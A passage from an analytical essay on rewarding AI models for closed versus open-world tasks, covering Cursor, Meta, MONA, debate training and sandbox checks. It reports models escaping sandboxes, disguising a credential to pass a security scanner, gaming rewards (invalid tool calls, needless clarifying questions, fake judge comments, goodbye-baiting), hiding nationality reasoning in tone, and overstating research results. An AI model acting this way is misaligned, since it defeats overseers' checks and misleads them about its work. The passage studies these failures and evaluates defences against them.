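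The message board exposed another gap in the definition of a closed domain, which covers contact with people and outside systems but doesn't mention contact between attempts. Reinforcement learning often runs dozens of attempts at the same task at the same time. If one attempt can leave a note for another, resetting each workspace afterwards won't prevent them from sharing a trick.

### Failures in longer tasks

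The longer an agent keeps trying to get around a barrier, the more likely it is to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an agent that makes a hundred attempts gets through about 63% of the time. A sandbox that has held for a year of short exercises may therefore fail within the first week when the exercises are long.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes a general-purpose model that the company had given to some of its staff and designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only on OpenAI's internal Slack. The task came from a public benchmark whose instructions said to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness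 in its sandbox, and published its work. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later benchmark records cited it.

On another occasion, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a login credential to get past the scanner, and it stated this purpose openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user. Each step might have looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged the cases they missed to be minor.

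The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. Training them to remember helped the new model stay within its instructions for longer. A developer could train this in a closed domain by giving an agent a limit at the start of a long exercise and having a program check hours later whether the agent was still keeping to it.

OpenAI discloses little else about the training, and doesn't identify the rewards or describe the environments. The failures could have come from training on long closed tasks, from some open-world reward, or from greater ability and persistence. The post is good evidence that developers should retest sandboxes when tasks get longer, but it doesn't show whether a ban on open-world rewards would have prevented the failures.

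### A checklist for a permitted environment

A reviewer could ask a developer to complete these checks before training, after confirming that the environment meets the definition of a closed domain:

1. Attack the sandbox with a model at least as capable as the one in training, and give it as much time as the longest episode allows. Repeat this for each new model and whenever episodes get longer. An old result shows only that an older model failed to get out.

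2. Search the workspace for anything that would help an agent cheat, including credentials, answers and grading files. Confirm that attempts running at the same time can't exchange messages or leave files for one another.

3. Look for the most profitable way to break the rules, and compare its score with the best honest score. If cheating pays more, change the task or add a penalty larger than the difference. Exclude tasks that nobody can complete honestly.

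4. Check the whole record of an attempt as well as its final state. In Shen's exercises, an agent could publish an invalid report and replace it later, so the final state looked fine. A fixed program should do this checking wherever the rule allows one.

5. Include some tasks in which the agent earns full marks for stopping. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a sandbox that scores only completion rewards going ahead in every situation. The shop agent should sometimes find that the repair needs a permission it doesn't have, and get full marks for reporting that.

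6. Measure cheating, concealment and overstepping before training begins, and estimate how much reward each one brings. Give priority to behaviour that is already fairly common and pays well, because training will increase it fastest.

7. Penalise violations only where the check is close to complete. Keep at least one less reliable monitor out of the reward, so that the model doesn't learn to evade it, and use that monitor to decide when people should investigate.

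8. Test several saved versions from the training run for reward-seeking, using opposite beliefs about the grader. Don't rely on asking the model or stating the grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised such questions as tests and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted.

9. Write down in advance which results will stop the run and who has the authority to stop it. One confirmed escape should be enough, even if the model's scores are still improving.

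## Estimating what a developer gives up

A developer that rewarded its models only for closed tasks could no longer train them on its customers' reactions. It would give up the difference between the best product it could build with those reactions and the best it could build without them. Several companies have published live tests of models trained on customers' behaviour, but most compared the new model with an older or simpler one. A drafter would learn more from a comparison with the best permitted alternative.

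### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor sells a code editor, and its model Composer works inside the editor as an agent. Jackson and colleagues explain how they train Composer on live use. The editor records how people respond to the model's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, then repeats using people's responses to the new version.

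Because the cycle is short, Cursor nearly always trains a model on reactions to that same model. If it used reactions to an earlier model, training could keep strengthening a habit after it had stopped helping. Even fresh reactions are noisy, so each update needs a great many of them.

One likely source of noise is that a real request produces only one attempt, whereas a simulator allows the usual comparison of many attempts at one task. A bad reaction from a user could therefore mean a bad edit or just a hard request. This problem came up in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's computing infrastructure. A failed attempt at a real request also annoys a customer, while one in a simulator wastes only computing time.

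Jackson and colleagues tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error. Cursor had used the method earlier on Tab, its autocomplete model. They call it "highly effective" there, but give no figures.

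### One more kept edit in 55

The source doesn't specify whether 2.28% is a relative change or a rise in percentage points. A relative change is more likely, because the same column gives a 10.3% fall in latency, and a percentage change in a length of time can only be relative.

To turn the percentage into edits, a reader needs to know how many edits users kept before, which Cursor hasn't published. Assume that it was 80%. The gain is then

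0.80 × 0.0228 ≈ 0.018,

or about one more kept edit in 55. If the figure were in percentage points, the gain would be one in 44. If users had kept only half of the edits before, a relative gain of 2.28% would mean one more in 88. For the follow-ups, assume that one request in ten used to draw a dissatisfied reply. A relative fall of 3.13% would then prevent one such reply in about 320 requests.

A developer needs a lot of users to measure effects this small. A common rule of thumb for the number of edits needed in each group of an A/B test is 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the share of edits that users keep and d is the difference the developer wants to detect. The assumed figures give about 7,500 edits per group, or 15,000 in total. Cursor could probably collect them quickly. If the web shop's agent made 1,000 edits a month, the shop would need 15 months for a single test. Companies with very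 large numbers of users would therefore lose the most from a restriction, though their customers would lose some of the benefit too.

Nor can the gain keep repeating. Ten successive improvements of 2.28% would take the share of kept edits from 80% to 100%.

### Clicks and sales

Advertising gives developers a more obvious reason to train on customers, because the reward is close to what the business sells. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers collected past ads that differed only in wording, trained a reward model to predict which version would attract more clicks, and used its scores to train a language model with 7 billion weights.

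For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that had only learned to imitate a curated set of ads. The test covered about 640,000 ad variations. The outcome-trained model raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the increase of just under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with the outcome-trained model also created 18.5% more variations, so they seem to have preferred its suggestions.

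The comparison model had not been trained on ad performance or given any reinforcement learning for the task, so Meta might have gained part of the 6.7% by rewarding clear, lively writing, as judged by another language model, instead of ad performance. But Jiang and colleagues ran only one round of training on old data, and they expect repeated rounds on the model's own ads to let it adapt to new trends. The test therefore gives a reasonable idea of what Meta gained, but not of what it would have lost under a restriction.

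Meta rewarded clicks because purchase data was too sparse and noisy. *SalesLoop* (2026) came closer to using revenue. It applied reinforcement learning to feedback on sales performance to rank potential buyers of an expensive durable product. In a 160-day test, conversions rose by 4.7% in one provincial market, which was barely statistically significant, and by 8.7% in another. Each salesperson converted between 1.6 and 2.7 more leads over the whole period. Rewards close to revenue can evidently work over several months, at least for a model that only ranks a list.

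### The customer as the hard part to simulate

Cursor has two arguments against confining training to simulations. The first, from Jackson and colleagues, is that a developer can make a fairly good copy of the computer Composer runs on, but that it is much harder to copy the person giving the instructions. A model of that person introduces errors, which training on real users avoids.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured those errors in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, then compared them with 31 language models playing the same parts. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human behaviour and judgement, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, which raised the agent's success rate. They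 gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tried something else instead of objecting. Their ratings were also too generous, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale.

An agent trained on such customers could learn to depend on patience and clear instructions that real people don't provide. How much this matters depends on the job. A test suite can settle whether the discount codes work, so a simulated customer adds little. If the shop's owner asks the agent to "tidy up the checkout", the agent has to work out what the owner wants. Requests like this are common. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task description in CursorBench, a test drawn from real sessions of Cursor's engineers, is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests in the report.

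Even the computer takes some work to copy. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Cursor therefore makes the copy more faithful by running each exercise on its own virtual machine, connecting it to a duplicate of Cursor's servers and controlling traffic to the internet. A developer under a restriction could do all of this, so the mismatch that a restriction makes hard to remove comes mainly from the user.

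### Whether users expose cheating

The second argument is that real users expose cheating that a simulator would reward. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because any step between a user's reaction and the reward may be flawed. They describe two cases.

Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its score. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

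In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by writing none. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not distinguish between enough questions and too many. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the change through its own monitoring and altered the reward.

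Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, while real people with work to finish are less forgiving, so each attempt at cheating becomes a kind of bug report. Their own cases support this only weakly. Users whose tasks failed after a broken call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples. Monitoring, rather than user complaints, caught the needless questions.

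Users can also reward the cheating. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether a user would react to a message with a heart. In a live test, the version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the gain was roughly 28 hearts per 100,000 messages. People often send a heart as they leave a conversation, and the model learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. A version with a weaker reward for hearts received 9.7% more of them and lost 4% in helpfulness.

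Live tests can miss even a visible fault. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that suggests edits as a programmer types. During development, the model sometimes put the right code a line or more from where it belonged. Neither the existing offline tests nor the live experiments revealed this, and the team found it by using the product.

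Tampering that users can't see is an even harder problem. If Composer suppresses an error message without fixing the error, the edit may stay in the code for months, and training will reward it as a success. Jackson and colleagues say that increasing the reward improves the model if the reward "truly captures what users want", but it fails to do so when a fault is hidden from users. Waiting longer before scoring would expose more of these faults, but it would also create the longer horizon that worries Christiano.

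A developer can also get the bug reports without training on live use. It can read complaints, reproduce the fault in a sealed environment and write a test for it, if the restriction allows this kind of maintenance. Cursor's second argument therefore supports monitoring live use closely more than it supports training on it.

### Better products and more capable models

Kept edits, clicks and hearts show how well a product suits its users, but not whether a model has become better at reasoning or at unfamiliar work. Cursor runs its capability tests during the live cycle to check that nothing has got worse, and Jackson and colleagues report no gain on those tests from live training.

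The large gains in capability that Cursor has published came with other training. For Composer 2, it took the open model Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large body of code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives these scores, all measured with Cursor's own software:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
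|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

The last two columns show scores on public tests, the first of programming and the second of command-line work. Kimi's developer reports 73.0 on the programming test with its own software, so Composer 2's advantage on that test may be slight. The other gains are substantial. The report doesn't separate the effects of the extra code and reinforcement learning, and some of the rewards, such as those for communication style, might not count as closed. Still, a restriction on live rewards would have allowed most of this training.

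Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor has to teach reasoning and tool use in simulation before it trains on live use, because people won't use a bad model and so won't supply feedback on it. Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano hoped that it would one day contribute more.

Evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that companies generally confine reinforcement learning to one narrow component of a working system, and that many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data.

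All of this concerns short feedback loops and fairly narrow products. We can infer little from it about an agent rewarded for running a business over several months, which might learn general skills that it couldn't learn in any simulation. Cursor is already moving towards longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return to an agent only every few hours, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, because users would be judging finished work. Live rewards could then become more valuable as their horizons grow longer.

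### What logs and simulated users recover

A developer that gave up live training might still learn from records of past use. Meta's ad model did this, so its 6.7% gain came without live training. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used records from a code-completion tool at Tencent. When a programmer finished with a passage, the system saved the final code, and another language model trimmed it to the length of a useful suggestion. The researchers then trained the completion model to produce the trimmed code, with no reward for the outcome.

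Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it rose from about 25% to 37.6%. The starting model was small and had learned only from static data, and the internal figures compare different months, not randomly chosen groups, so the large apparent advantage over Cursor's result may be misleading. Dong and colleagues also warn that a programmer's final code may be a quick hack, which the model would then learn to imitate.

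A restriction's wording determines whether developers could still use these methods. The sample definition would forbid Meta's reward model, because Meta fitted it to users' clicks. It is less clear whether the definition would forbid *Echo*, since *Echo* copies what people wrote and doesn't score what the model did. Developers would give up much less under a rule that banned only live training, but the reward could still depend on customers' behaviour.

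Simulated users are the other substitute, and the results are mixed. *CollabLLM* (2025) trained a model on simulated conversations and then tested it with 201 people writing documents. Their satisfaction rose by 17.6% and their time spent fell by 10.4%. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a similar system called UserRL whose gains also persisted in tests with people.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants trained with two kinds of user simulator. Real people judged each against the untrained assistant. The assistant trained with a language model playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance, while the one trained with a simulator fitted to human data won 58.1%. The better simulator relied on the kind of data that a strict rule would keep out of rewards.

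None of these experiments included a version trained on live reactions, so they can't show what fraction of the live gain a substitute recovers.

Developers might miss live testing more than live rewards. Microsoft trained its Copilot model on rewards from another language model, but used A/B tests to decide which version to release. It tested 24 candidates this way, and 20 completed the tests. Across those 20, no link between offline scores and live results was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the ten candidates in the second phase, at least five significantly reduced the amount of accepted code that users kept. A rule that also banned choosing between versions based on users' behaviour would have made it harder for Microsoft to avoid releasing one of those five. Han and colleagues predicted live results more successfully, with a correlation of 0.95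 between predicted and actual heart reactions across ten models. But they were predicting one simple reaction, and they caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict.

### An estimate for the web shop

The loss from giving up live rewards can be written as

loss = N × b × g × (1 − s),

where N is the number of edits, b is the share that users kept before live training, g is the relative gain from it, and s is the fraction of that gain that permitted methods recover. Assume that the shop's agent makes 1,000 edits a month, that b is 80%, and that Cursor's 2.28% applies. If permitted methods recover nothing, the shop loses about 18 kept edits a month. If they recover half, it loses nine. At 20 minutes of an engineer's time for each rejected edit, that is six hours a month or three.

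The estimate counts every kept edit as a good one. If live training also taught the agent to hide faults, and one kept edit in 200 contained a fault that took 90 minutes to repair later, the shop would have about four of these a month. Repairing them would take about six hours, which would cancel the entire gain.

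## Training for valuable work that no program can check

A test suite can show whether a web shop's discount codes work, but not whether the shop should open a second warehouse. Much of management and scientific research involves judgments like the warehouse decision, which no program can check. A developer allowed to reward results only on closed, checkable tasks needs another way to train models for this work.

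### What makes a task trainable

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when checks take only seconds, can run in large numbers at once, track quality closely and can rank solutions as better or worse.

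Repairing the discount codes meets these conditions if the developer scores each repair on a large set of tests. The warehouse decision meets none of them, because the owner and the accountant may disagree about what success means, the results take years, and a good decision can fail because of a recession. Some proposals also take far longer to check than to make. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which would take years to test.

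A developer can make some tasks checkable by preparing an answer key. For example, a strategy model could practise on the shop's past quarters, for which the sales are already known. But the sample definition given earlier would forbid this, because the score would depend on customers' recorded behaviour.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But Wei also notes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have agreed answers and fast, reliable checks. We can therefore learn little from them about tasks that lack such answers and checks. The law is a useful rule of thumb for where progress is easy, but it doesn't rule out training on slower and less certain judgements.

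### Approval in place of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025; senior author Rohin Shah) describes a way to train on such judgements when a task has several steps. The method's name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, while an overseer looks ahead and decides whether that step is promising.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in situation s_i learns to choose the action a_i that maximises

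r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ · r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² · r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …]

where r is the reward for a step, E is an average over what may happen next, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent therefore learns to act now in ways that raise its later rewards, and tampering with a later check is one such way. MONA removes the later rewards and maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the whole task. The overseer has to give this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In practice, the developer cuts each recorded episode into single steps and trains on each step as if it were a complete episode.

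Suppose the shop's agent writes tests for the discount codes and then writes code to pass them. Its code passes with probability 1 if the tests are easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. An engineer who reads the tests gives the easy ones an approval score of 0.2 and the thorough ones 0.9.

| First step | Engineer's approval | Chance that the code passes | Value of the step in outcome training | Value of the step in MONA |
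|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

MONA teaches the agent to write thorough tests instead of the easy ones it learns to write under outcome training. In the second step, MONA still rewards the agent for passing the tests, but by then the agent can no longer change them.

A developer might hope to get the same effect by adding the engineer's approval to the outcome reward. That works only if approval counts for enough. With a weight w on approval, the easy tests still win whenever

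0.2w + 1 > 0.9w + 0.6,

which is true for any w below about 0.57. Farquhar and colleagues gave the score for writing tests one-tenth of the weight of the score for the code. At that weight the easy tests are worth 1.02 and the thorough ones 0.69. Step-by-step supervision can therefore fail if the final result also influences the training of earlier steps.

MONA can help even when the overseer misses the problem. If the engineer had given both sets of tests 0.9, training would not have favored either, and the agent would probably have kept its initial habits. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that an agent trained by MONA has an incentive to influence its current situation and the rewards for its current step, but not any later situation or reward. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

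The MONA paper also proves that MONA can do better than imitation. If the approval score equals the value an expert would expect to get by taking over after the step, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

### Experiments with tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

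After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote code that sorted it. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

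The loan task tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. Gemini summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its own summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

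The agent with ordinary training scored above 0.4 and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to base its decision on the tone. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationality on each application. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without this change. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, though. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent with ordinary training still used tone.

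In the camera task, a simple grid game, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box falling. The agent could push in both boxes and score twice if it first blocked the camera with one of them. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's scores less accurate, agents needed to look further ahead to do well. Even with very inaccurate scores, there was still a planning horizon at which agents did well without cheating. In another test, an agent that initially cheated every time stopped after MONA training.

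These results support the theory, but the researchers designed each task to contain a trick that earned extra reward, and the tasks for language models had only two steps. A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents to learn to collude in a series of auctions under ordinary training but not under MONA. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on competitive bidding under both methods.

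### Keeping results out of the approval

The protection depends on how the overseer sets the score. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a separate, fixed copy of Gemini, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval score. The agent went back to signalling nationality through tone, because the copy responded to the tone.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce approval scores, from safest to least safe. They apply to the shop as follows, if the agent proposes a spring price cut:

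| How the owner scores the price cut | Remaining danger |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the owner carried out the rest of the plan | The agent learns only plans that the owner could complete |
| Predicts whether it would help if the agent carried out the rest | The agent may make a poor step look good |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hidden trick will work and score it highly |
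| Carries out the rest, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may nudge the owner into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | The agent may learn any trick that the simulator allows |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the result | The same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. But the sample definition forbids scores that depend on customers' predicted behaviour, and an owner can't judge a price cut without predicting how customers will respond. A drafter who wants to permit MONA for business decisions therefore needs an exception for an overseer's advance judgement.

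The exception would also have to deal with what the overseer learns over time. If the price cut fails, the owner will probably give the next proposal to cut prices a lower score. That seems harmless, and forbidding it would mean changing owners constantly. But the owner must not go back and lower the original proposal's score, because that would bring back the problem of late re-scoring.

### Whether approval produces capable models

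Steven Byrnes accepts that this kind of training avoids directly reinforcing attempts to gain power in the real world, but objects that it will produce weak models. He argues that an agent trained this way chooses each step for how it will look to the overseer rather than for whether it helps the project succeed, so the project advances only as far as the overseer can tell useful steps from useless ones.

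That standard is hard to meet because the overseer hasn't done the work. Byrnes imagines an AI system designing an aircraft that proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question may be the right one, but an overseer would need to understand most of the design to know that, and would have to prefer it to thousands of other sensible questions that would get the project nowhere. Steps taken to learn something are especially hard to judge, since their value depends on what the agent already knows and suspects.

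Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this. They cite a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move because a human overseer wouldn't have approved it. But they argue that judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that overseers can put a lot of effort into judging, for instance by commissioning research.

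The disagreement depends partly on where a model's abilities come from. Byrnes was again writing about brain-like AI, and acknowledged that for systems of the time, training on approval might not reduce capability and might even improve it. A language model has already learned from pre-training how engineers investigate a problem, so approval may only need to encourage habits it already has. No published result settles the question for long projects, and the two-step experiments are too short to do so.

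MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that fits in a single step, such as flattering a user or writing the expected test results into the code. The developer therefore has to keep steps small enough to judge, which is difficult if one step can be a large change to the shop's software. An agent may also find a longer trick by chance. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for most systems of early 2025, and recommended MONA only where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

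Byrnes adds that MONA may not prevent long-term goals. To predict what an overseer will approve, a model has to think about the future much as the overseer does, and it may come to care about that future. Such a goal would help it earn approval, so training would reinforce the goal until the model had a chance to act on it.

Human approval is also expensive. If an engineer needs ten minutes to judge each step and training requires 100,000 judgements, the work takes more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Developers will therefore want another model to do most of the judging.

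### Models as graders

Developers already use model graders, usually with a rubric, for office work and other tasks without a fixed check. For the warehouse decision, a rubric might require the plan to consider rent, staffing and the risk that demand will fall. A model can meet this requirement by mentioning all three without analysing any of them.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), measured how quickly a grader of this kind fails. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct. They knew the answers but didn't use them in this training, so they could track the model's true accuracy as it learned to produce solutions the judge would accept.

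Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write in authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

When trained with the known answers as its reward, the same model rose from slightly below 67% to a peak of 77.3%. Training with the grader achieved more than half of that gain. But a developer could get that much only by stopping at the peak, and one training a model on business plans would have no answer key to show where the peak was.

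Two simple remedies made things worse. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, the model learned to exploit it faster. When the model had to set out its solutions in numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly.

### Debate

Debate adds a critic to help the judge. One copy of the model writes a solution, another copy argues that it is wrong, and the judge reads both before deciding. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to play both parts and asked the judge for eight votes in each debate. If the solution won six of them, the copy that wrote it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

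Debate raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, about two percentage points above the single-model method. That recovers

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the remaining gap to training on known answers. More importantly for work without an answer key, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, so a developer would lose less by stopping at the wrong time. Training was slower, partly because half of it went into the critic.

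The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think this happens by default unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words controlled the problem, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even with these limits, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems and rarely conceded late in training, although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

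A weaker judge made the critic bolder, and it regularly invented quotations from the solution. When the author could reply to the critic, accuracy nearly matched that of debates with the standard judge. In another test, the researchers instructed the author to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and the author went back to solving the problems. That is encouraging, but a prompted instruction is much easier to override than a learned goal.

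Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, where an objection to a proof is either right or wrong and a careful judge can often find out which. An objection to a warehouse plan, however, may rest on a guess about next year's rents, and a judge could easily prefer the more confident debater.

Under the sample definition, debate has the same problem as a rubric, because a language model decides the score. A drafter could permit both by treating the grader's verdict as advance approval, as long as the grader sees only the work and not the results of using it. Developers could then train models for management and research without rewarding open-world results, but the rule would allow graders that a model can learn to fool.

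### Simulated workplaces

A developer can use a simulated company to reward the results of a decision without affecting a real business. The agent could open the warehouse, manage its staff for a simulated year and see how costs changed. This would recover some of the benefit lost by relying on advance approval, because the agent could discover a good plan that no overseer would have recognised.

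It would also bring back the incentive to cheat over many steps. In Farquhar and colleagues' ranking, approval based on an agent's results in a simulator gives up most of MONA's benefits. They say a developer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning there. The remaining protection is that training can't reward the agent for exploiting anything the simulator leaves out.

An agent can also learn bad management from what the simulator leaves out. If simulated employees never resign, the agent will learn that unpaid overtime raises output with no downside. Cursor considers people the hardest part of its own simulations, and managing people is most of a manager's job. A fixed program can check whether the agent ordered stock on time, but the longer-term result depends on how the simulator's designers believe customers and employees behave, so the agent learns those beliefs, including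 the mistaken ones.

A simulator can instead help an overseer judge a single action. Liang and colleagues (2025), cited by Farquhar and colleagues, proposed showing human raters a simulated outcome of a chatbot's advice before they scored it, to discourage flattery. An adviser that flatters the shop's owner would lose its advantage if the owner could see the simulated outcome of its advice. But approval would then depend on outcomes again, which is how the hidden signals returned in the loan task. Simulated outcomes therefore suit single pieces of advice better than long projects.

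### How current models do on unchecked work

A developer might not need any of these substitutes if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work. AI research is a useful test of this because it combines programming, which models can practise against fixed checks, with judgement, which they mostly can't.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-devised method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's brought no improvement.

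Both models claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Newer models whose training data probably described the human method did better but still didn't match it.

This task had a clear numerical score, so the lack of a check can't fully explain the failure. The models could measure whether an idea worked, but they didn't find a good one.

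In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the numerical score as well. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and computing time for experiments. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

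The agents completed all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing equipment, but their judgement was much worse. They began with sensible hypotheses but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when given one of the questions.

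The AI reviewers' good performance suggests that a developer could train research judgement by rewarding papers that such reviewers rate highly. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewers could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

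These experiments don't establish that training on checkable tasks caused the weakness. The companies don't disclose how they divided these models' training, and research judgement may be hard to learn by any method. The samples are also very small. Kirgis and colleagues' graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the team had argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research, which may partly explain its poor result in Epoch's experiment.

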